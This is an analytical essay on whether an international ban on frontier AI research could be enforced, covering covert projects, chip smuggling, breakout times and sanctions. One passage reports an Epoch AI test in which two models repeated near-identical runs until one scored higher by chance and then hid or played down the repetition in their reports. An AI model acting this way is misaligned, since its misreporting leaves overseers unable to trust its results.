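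As with AI, few people have the skills to edit human embryos, and they depend on colleagues, journals and employers who can shut them out. The threat of exclusion works well when almost the whole profession agrees. Biologists mostly thought He Jiankui's experiment was reckless and medically pointless, and nobody stood to earn much by repeating it. AI researchers disagree about the danger, and their work is among the most profitable in the world. Until a ban changed researchers' opinions, one who broke it could expect more sympathy than He Jiankui received.

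The two bans also differ in how much harm a violation could do. The editing of three children harmed no one outside their families, so the rule against editing could survive a violation. Advocates of an AI ban think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, but a single forbidden AI paper would not produce one. It would make the next step somewhat easier, and the authorities would have time to react unless that step was the one that produced a superintelligence.

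### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A ban on research can at least slow the arrival of new methods, but it doesn't restrict models that people already have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees. Once the company publishes the weights, however, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without its permission.

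Open models have sometimes followed the leading models closely. According to Epoch AI's essay, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within a few months, with less training compute. If the best open models were only months behind when a ban took effect, anyone who had saved a copy would still have something close to the best AI in the world, and the ban would stop the leading developers from pulling further ahead.

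Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unregistered, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could just about run such a model. Running unmonitored, the same chips would take about ten weeks to reach the agreement's cap of 10^23 FLOP for improving an old model.

It is hard to be certain that a model's weights have been destroyed, even if the company never published them. During training, developers spread copies of the model across many chips and save it repeatedly. One employee could keep a copy, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to a foreign government that no copies survive. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would therefore have to monitor even the owners of small clusters.

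### Whether AI could replace the missing researchers

A model that can do AI research would undermine the research ban, because a group with few scientists could run copies of the model instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help. But Anthropic also said its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

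An 11-week outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports this. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

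*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a method without help. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to find a new post-training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older ideas. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and they hid or played down the repetition in their reports. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better but still fell short of its method.

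These findings are compatible because Anthropic's models have huge amounts of computing and work alongside skilled people who can notice false results and make the biggest decisions. Much of the work is also engineering, which is easy to check because a program either runs or does not. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter sceptical of rapid change, also distinguishes tasks with a clear test of success from open-ended research. An underground group would have few experts to catch a model's misleading claims. It could match the computing used in Epoch AI's test, since 16 chips provide 3,000 hours of chip time in about eight days, but the models achieved very little with that amount.

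If AI does a quarter of the work and people remain the bottleneck for the rest, each researcher gets about a third more done. For 100 researchers to match the output of 100,000, AI would have to do 99.9 percent of the work. A small network would therefore gain only modestly from partial automation, but under full automation its number of human researchers would hardly matter.

Beyond that point, progress might speed itself up. Economists describe this with a number, r, where doubling all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even on the same chips. Epoch AI's essay reports estimates on both sides of 1. Its author thinks the need for large training runs would probably prevent such runaway progress, but still gives a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year once AI research is automated.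 The need for large training runs would limit a group with 16 chips far more than a company with hundreds of thousands.

The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is already in doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If open models reach a similar level within months, governments that adopted the agreement in 2027 might have to monitor what people do with AI as well as who trains it. A government that left the agreement could use its own researchers, the best models on its territory and whole data centres to run them, while a private group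 would have only published models and a few chips.

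## Whether a state's defection would succeed

A government that secretly breaks an AI agreement keeps its access to chips and permitted AI until somebody finds out, so its success depends on staying hidden. The coalition will respond at once to a government that leaves openly, which would then have to move quickly to succeed.

### What a secret state project would have to hide

A government has a great advantage over an underground group in hiding a site, because the police and power companies that might look for it answer to the government. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts detection methods by the cooperation they need. Screening electricity records requires help from the utility, and surveillance aircraft need permission to enter the country's airspace. A violating government could refuse both or supply false records, but satellites can observe the country without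 anyone's consent.

Satellites reliably find only large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A disguised site would be even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect those at the upper end to be difficult to hide. At the speed assumed for the draft agreement's limits, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

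In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because a developer can train one model across several modest sites and very few companies make the chips. This looks feasible for new chips, since inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre and halt any factory they could not monitor. Finding chips sold before the agreement would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

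National totals are even less certain. Two independent estimates put China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but the researchers trust the figure only to within a factor of ten. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of China's would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents, too few to notice in a total that could be wrong by millions. Inspectors would therefore need records of individual chips. Many of those records would be missing, because smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

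A violator could also hide chips inside a declared data centre, where the extra heat and electricity use would attract less attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a method from nuclear inspections and checking the building's design for secret rooms. That works only where inspectors may enter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (May 2026) reported that the American government had secretly approved a large purchase of advanced chips for its intelligence services. At 2025 prices, $9 billion would buy about 290,000 H100s. It is hard to imagine Washington showing Chinese inspectors what those chips were doing. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off or disconnect its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would reveal no secrets, but the agencies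 would lose the use of the chips.

The same purchase suggests that spending is a weak clue to a secret project. The 42,000 missing Chinese chips would cost about $1.3 billion, which a large country could hide in a classified budget. But newspapers learned of the American purchase from current and former officials, and a state may find it harder to keep people quiet than to hide spending. A secret project would also need some of the few researchers who can train frontier models, and their colleagues would notice if they disappeared. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. A ban on AI research would remove that clue, because every researcher in the field would stop publishing, so inspectors would have to rely on regular interviews.

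Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, citing strong precedents for such methods. They are more cautious about technology. For example, a chip's responses to signals from servers around the world could prove its location, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake them. Most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of development, although inspectors with enough access could do much of the work by hand. Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A's monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

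### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst precedent for verification is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, signed on the first day and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian medicines, did much of the work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that more than 60,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons in the late 1980s.

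Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior insider to expose the programme, after he defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop, but Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories.

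The programme therefore ran for 17 years after the signing before a senior insider revealed it, and for about 20 years in all. In a programme of that size, each member's chance of talking in a given year must have been far below the 2 percent assumed for a private group. Many employees knew only their own part of the work. The government also controlled travel and could punish relatives, and many scientists believed the United States was cheating too.

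An AI agreement would have several advantages over the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet programme also used fermenters and other ordinary equipment that the country could make itself, while AI chips depend on a narrow supply chain. Iran's uranium enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow is a more hopeful comparison, because it needed both a large building and unusual machines. The American, British and French governments revealed it in 2009, more than two years before Iran began enriching uranium there.

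However, discovering a violation too late would do more harm with AI. The Soviet Union gained little from its secret weapons because it could not threaten anyone with something it denied having, but a government that secretly built a superintelligence would not need to keep it secret afterwards.

### What the Plan A estimates assume

Plan A gives a secret project a roughly 10 percent chance of surpassing the top human experts undetected before 2040, assuming that China diverts about 500,000 H100-equivalents before the deal takes effect and runs the operation competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The secret project would have a two-hundredth as many chips as the world uses for AI research, and a thirtieth as many as a leading laboratory had before the deal.

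The planners expect a secret project to need more than a decade for work that the companies, without a deal, would have finished in about a year. One planner's explanation is that computing power drives most progress. If computing power drove all progress, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would need 30 years to do a year's work. Published research would shorten that, because Plan A requires companies to reveal their methods. The planners try to limit this help by having legal AI advance mainly through additional chips, which a secret project cannot copy, rather than better algorithms. They also assume that monitors would stop the project from using the legal expert-level models for its research.

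Each assumption could fail. A cheaper training method would help the secret project even if everyone else had it too, and a state could steal a model's weights. Gan's model, which rests on different assumptions, gives a much shorter time, about a year. The planners are confident that no secret project would survive undetected until 2040, partly because they expect reliable lie detectors and better chip monitoring by then.

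They are much less confident about the deal itself, giving it only about a 50 percent chance of lasting in good order until 2040. Astral Codex Ten cites two arms control precedents. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

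### Breakout time

Arms control experts use breakout time to measure how much warning an inspection regime provides. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. After the United States left and Iran expanded its programme, American officials put the figure at about 12 days in 2023. Other governments could have used a year to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare an attack, but would have had little time for any of these in 12 days.

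A defecting state would have to expel the inspectors, reconnect the chips, train the model, and then test and improve it. Only the training time is easy to calculate. The table uses the speed assumed for the draft agreement's limits. Nobody knows which column, if any, shows enough training for superintelligence.

| Chips available (H100-equivalents) | 10^26 FLOP (Grok-3's scale) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
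|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000: 1.5 percent of China's estimated stock | 4 weeks | 9 months | 7.5 years | 75 years |
| 290,000: what $9 billion would have bought in 2025 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 13 months | 11 years |
| 500,000: the secret project in Plan A | 2 days | 3 weeks | 8 months | 6 years |
| 2.8 million: China's whole estimated stock | 10 hours | 4 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |

The real times would be longer, because China's chips are of many kinds and in many places, and laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments before the final run. But the ratios are still informative. If China seized its monitored chips, it would get 67 times as much computing power as the hidden 1.5 percent could provide. Inspections that found almost every chip would therefore slow secret cheating, but China could still defect quickly if it did so openly.

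The draft agreement requires twelve months' notice before withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This shorter period is meant for an honest member that discovers an outsider catching up and has to respond before it falls behind. A longer period helps the coalition when the withdrawing member is itself the threat.

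Treaty rules would not bind a determined defector. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it had nearly completed a notice period in 1993. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. In Finke's pessimistic scenario, where members cannot switch off each other's chips, the main reason to obey is that cheating would damage a country's reputation. That damage would matter to a government that expects to go on trading and negotiating, but much less to one that expects to dominate the world within a year.

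Plan A relies on remote switches and on data centres within the rival's reach, but these cover only the chips added since the deal. After a defection, both sides would still have the chips they held before the deal. They would also know better training methods, so the race would resume from a more advanced position than where it stopped.

Existing AI could also make breakout faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that once AI can automate AI research, a defector might break out very quickly even with few chips. Governments might then have to delete their best models and return to weaker ones, with no sure way to prove they had kept no copies.

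### Stockpiles and new factories

Chips that a government stockpiled before a ban would be especially easy to hide. In a warehouse they use no electricity, give off no heat and hardly wear out. They need no researchers, so almost nobody would have to know about them. Only purchase records and the people who moved the boxes could reveal them. The chips would produce nothing while the agreement lasted, but they would be ready for an open breakout. The coalition could not switch them off remotely and might not be able to bomb them.

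A secret cluster in constant use would gradually wear out. Suppose a tenth of its chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them. After ten years, 35 percent would be left. But if training methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman assumes under a ban, each remaining chip would achieve about 58 times as much. Together, the remaining chips could do the work of a cluster twenty times the original size. At this failure rate, the cluster would become less capable only if methods improved by less than about 11 percent a year. So governments cannot rely on hidden chips wearing out unless they also nearly halt research.

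Most defectors could not make new chips, because so few companies control the supply chain. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that any such factory would be easier to find than the hidden data centres it supplied. A country such as the United Arab Emirates or India would therefore have to defect with the chips it already had.

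China is the main exception. Under assumptions that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls very aggressive, Huawei would make four million AI chips in 2027. Together they would have about 2 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. That would be a crippling disadvantage in an open race, but it would matter much less if a ban had stopped everyone else from adding chips. Even if each Huawei chip did only a tenth of an H100's work, four million of them would equal 400,000 H100s, nearly as many as Plan A's secret project has. The coalition would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as control over ASML and TSMC.

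The United States would find it easiest to break out of a ban, because most of the world's AI computing power is on its territory, the leading developers are American, and its allies host the key suppliers. Even a regime that could hold back every other country might be unable to stop the United States, which had done most to create it.

### Leaving the chips in place or destroying them

Some readers of Plan A asked why governments willing to go so far would not remove the means of breakout altogether. One proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced factories and the lithography machines, then dispersing the engineers who knew how to build them. This reader guessed that a defector would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and retrain leading models, leaving plenty of time to revive the agreement. The researchers who drafted the agreement also think rebuilding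 might take a decade or more.

One of the planners answered that dismantling would make hidden chips more valuable. In Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips is far behind legal companies that have millions. If governments had destroyed all other chips, it might be the world's only serious AI project. By 2040 it might have improved its methods enough to be a few years from automating AI research, while other countries had nothing to respond with.

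The reader replied that the hidden chips would break down without replacements, that espionage would probably expose the project, and that leaders who had destroyed their own factories would not hesitate to bomb it. The reader added that a secret superintelligence would have far more to seize in Plan A's world of huge data centres and robot factories than in a world without them.

Dismantling is clearly better against open defection, because breakout would then take many years instead of weeks or months. Its effect on secret projects is uncertain. If open breakdown is the more likely failure, that favours dismantling, although the planners' 50 percent figure applies to their own deal and not to a ban. But people would lose most of the AI they already used, investors would lose fortunes, and destroying advanced factories would also affect phones and ordinary computers. Governments might also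 refuse an agreement they could not reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. Switching chips off under inspection would do less damage, but it would add little to breakout time, because a defector could switch them on again.

### When defection pays

Whether a government would try depends on more than its chance of success. In a simple model, defection pays if

p × V > (1 − p) × q × C,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the government would gain, q is the chance that punishment follows failure, and C is the cost of that punishment. If p is 0.1, the rough figure for Plan A's secret project, and punishment is certain, V has to exceed 9C. If the coalition would punish a failed attempt only three times in ten, V has to exceed only 2.7C.

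| Chance of success | Gain needed if punishment is certain | Gain needed if the chance of punishment is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9C | 2.7C |
| 0.3 | 2.3C | 0.7C |
| 0.5 | C | 0.3C |

Better inspections lower p, the chance that a defection succeeds, and a firmer coalition raises q, the chance of punishment. The two are about equally valuable here. Reducing the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the gain a defector needs nearly fourfold, and raising the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 1 raises it more than threefold. The Soviet biological weapons programme faced neither deterrent. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors, and when the American and British governments finally had proof, they complained in private and imposed no serious penalty.

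The AI Futures Project concludes from its low estimate of success that a covert project "would not be worth taking in the first place", but that does not follow from the estimate alone. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring lasting military supremacy might value it at far more than nine times the harm from sanctions. The conclusion holds only if the punishment is severe enough to deter such a leader and a coalition is willing to impose it, by force if necessary.

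If a government thinks the system would kill its own people too, V is negative for that government, and the coalition does not need to threaten it. This is the best reason to expect governments that accept the advocates' case to comply.

The argument that fear would prevent defection has a gap, as one reader of Plan A pointed out, because fear deters a government from building superintelligence much more than from cheating in general. Even a frightened government might want AI slightly stronger than its rival's, as long as it was still well short of the dangerous level, though nobody knows exactly where that level begins. Greater fear would lead both governments to agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain by exceeding it a little.

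A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a different objection, that a secret project could benefit China even if it never succeeded. The deal would still slow the United States while China cheated, and that might be a goal in itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a signature proves honest intentions, but China would get the same benefit by signing and complying. If China were caught cheating, the United States would probably end the deal and speed up again, so a government that valued the slowdown highly would have more to lose by cheating. If R is the value of slowing the rival, C in the formula becomes C + R. With p at 0.1, certain punishment and R worth half of C, the gain needed to justify cheating rises from 9C to 13.5C.

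A stronger motive for a secret project is insurance against the deal's collapse. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance of collapse, and a hidden project would then give it a head start worth as much as C, the loss from being punished. That adds 0.5C to the project's expected benefit. If p, the chance of winning in secret, is 0.1 and punishment is certain, the gain from winning needed to justify the project falls from 9C to 4C. If the chance of punishment is only 0.3, the project is worthwhile even if the government expects no gain from winning in secret. These numbers are invented, and a government would have to consider that its own cheating might cause the collapse. But stockpiling chips and keeping a small team of trained researchers would cost a large state little, and each side would have reason to suspect the other of doing so.

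## Export denial, sanctions and inducements

Before it threatens force, a coalition can offer a reluctant government benefits for joining the ban or penalise it for refusing. It can also withhold hardware, which limits what a country can build even if its leaders still refuse to join. Scher and colleagues would first offer security and access to permitted AI, then use export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions if the offers failed. No coalition has tried this against a country's whole AI programme. The closest evidence comes from the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022, and from nuclear and environmental treaties.

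### Offers of access and security

The coalition's founders would control most of the world's AI hardware. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The strongest models run on their developers' own servers, so the coalition could let a foreign ministry or hospital use one and withdraw access later. Providing chips is riskier because the recipient keeps them if it changes sides. The draft agreement gives up part of this advantage by letting non-members rent time in members' data centres.

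A company can open an account for a new customer in a day, but agreements about whole data centres take much longer. American officials spent months helping to broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and they failed to reach a broader one with the Emirati government. The Carnegie Endowment analysts who describe these negotiations doubted that Washington had enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once. A standard offer to every country would be quicker, though a government could still hold out for better terms, or accept the offer and then violate it.

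Governments that fear a neighbour may care more about protection than about AI. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan depended on American troops or arms and had no other protector, and the United States used these alliances to press both to stop work on nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Taiwan later resumed the work and gave it up for good in 1988, after a senior scientist defected with the evidence.

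Ukraine's experience makes security assurances a weaker inducement. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government asked to give up advanced AI would want a firmer guarantee, such as a defence treaty or foreign troops on its soil.

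### Denying chips and the machines that make them

The United States shares control over exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with a few allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. But the United States still needs cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment in chip factories. Carnegie's analysts warned that if Washington restricted sales to its allies too, these countries might stop cooperating or even lift their existing bans.

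A ban on chip sales takes effect within days, but the target keeps the chips it already owns. The effects of a ban on chipmaking equipment take years to appear and last longer. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. Epoch AI expects SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process until at least the end of the decade, while the Taiwanese company TSMC plans to reach 1.4 nanometres by 2029.

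The nearest thing to a worldwide licensing system was the diffusion rule of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Even this rule was far looser than a ban would need, because it let a company in the middle group buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At the speed assumed for the draft agreement's limits, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the ban's threshold, in a week.

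The United States then both tightened and loosened its chip controls on China within a year. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, having previously refused them by default. Sales of each product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few. China had already restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. A country that wants its own chip industry may therefore refuse chips that a rival is willing to sell.

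In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules again by announcing controls on remote access, meaning the use of chips in one country by a customer in another (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

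The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. That is sensible for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but a coalition that wanted to stop all training above 10^24 FLOP would need a limit dozens of times lower.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000. It discounted these for false allegations and for chips that may never have arrived, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, which accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimate. A second method, based on the number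 of dealers in China and how much each sold, gave a similar figure.

Chip smuggling into China grew from an estimated 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The US banned the H20 for part of 2025, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS (2025)). Sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers considered the data unreliable.

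More recent evidence points to a larger trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 940,000 chips if all of them were H100s with the cooling Parshall assumes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents is probably higher. The estimate relies partly on customs statistics, in which China records far more servers arriving than its trading partners record sending. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but the average price in 2026 was so high that many of the machines were probably built for AI. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also concluded from six months of government records that its own count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

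The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder with running a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, and he pleaded not guilty (Fortune (2026)). The company is not charged. In December, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman whose companies they accuse of hiding the real buyers, some of whom allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), two of the three defendants named in the new indictment are at large. Prosecutors also allege that replica servers passed American inspections after the real ones had left for China. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore have to test chips as well as count servers.

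Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CyberScoop contrasts this denial with the indictments that followed. Suppliers have since become more careful. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia wanted its overseas cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of one rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The price suggests that enforcement has made chips scarcer, but a government that expected AI to decide its future would pay much more.

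For a coalition, the amount that gets through matters more than the share it stops. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, were only about 3 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Yet that is more than the AI Futures Project assumes for a secret Chinese project, and the chips could perform 10^28 FLOP in about six months if they were gathered in one place, though they are spread among many owners. Smugglers also had a huge market where they could legally sell the chips, since China does not enforce American export law.

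### How far the controls have held China back

Both sides in this dispute have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and its paper *2028* (2026) calls the export controls "incredibly successful". The paper says those laboratories have stayed close to the American ones through talent, loopholes in the rules and the distillation of American models, and that closing the loopholes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent while local competitors grew stronger.

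The hardware figures favour Anthropic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia sells the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, and smuggling in ten times the domestic memory supply that year would raise the figure only to about 11 percent. Huawei has done better than that so far partly because it stockpiled foreign memory and processors. A coalition that announces restrictions long before it enforces them could allow the same kind of stockpiling.

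The best Chinese models are still only some months behind the best American ones. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since copying a result takes much less computing power than achieving it first. Chinese developers have also complained about the chip shortage, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. However, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so some of them might have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without controls. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

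The shortage of chips would probably matter more under a ban. Foreign models would stop improving, so a holdout would soon have nothing new to copy and would depend on experiments run on its own chips.

### Visas and frozen assets

Any government can refuse visas or freeze property in its own territory overnight. The people affected can move their money to a friendlier country, and leaders who rarely travel may not care. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days, but Russia continued the war. These measures work better as a warning to officials and businessmen with money and children abroad than as a way to change a policy their government considers vital.

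A visa ban on scientists could help the holdout. In 1950 American authorities accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. A coalition that wanted to weaken a foreign AI project would do better to bar the officials in charge from entry and offer the project's researchers visas and jobs.

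### How often sanctions succeed

The next step would be to cut the country's trade, investment and access to banks. The best-known count of how often this works is in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. The book scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the two scores multiply to at least 9. By that standard, sanctions worked in 34 percent of 204 cases. They succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30 percent of the time when it was a major change of policy. Giving up advanced AI would be a major change of policy for any country already developing it.

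The political scientist Robert Pape put the success rate of sanctions far below 34 percent. In 1997 he re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. In 18 of the others, he argued, the target had yielded to military force. His standard may be too strict for this purpose, because a coalition would combine sanctions with other pressure and would not need to know which of them worked.

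Both counts leave out governments that complied because they expected to be punished otherwise. In a 2014 study, Nicholas Miller found that countries heavily dependent on the United States almost stopped starting nuclear weapons programmes after American law began to threaten sanctions for it in the late 1970s. The countries that went ahead had less to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed. If AI follows the same pattern, sanctions would deter the United Arab Emirates much more reliably than North Korea, and the coalition should announce them before any country defects.

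### Secondary sanctions

Secondary sanctions punish third parties that do business with the target. The United States can impose them because most international banks need dollars, and China could use access to its market in a similar way. They can work quickly. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, the authorities in Macau froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere began closing North Korean accounts. North Korea boycotted nuclear talks for about a year and tested its first nuclear bomb during that time. It returned to the talks in December 2006 and got the money back in June 2007.

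Companies often cut back more than the rules require. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, after BIS tightened its controls in November, Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for some data centre projects. A holdout that needed foreign builders, lenders and insurers for a data centre could lose them in the same way.

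The effect of sanctions can fade, as it did with Iran. American and European measures cut Iran's oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to around 1.1 million in 2013, and that November Iran accepted an interim nuclear deal. After the United States left the final agreement in 2018, it again threatened foreign buyers with sanctions. Exports fell below half a million barrels a day, but Iran responded by enriching more uranium. Its exports later recovered, with about 90 percent of the oil going to China. Unlike the second campaign, the first offered relief in return for limits that Iran could accept and had the support of most major powers.

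### North Korea, Libya and the ozone treaty

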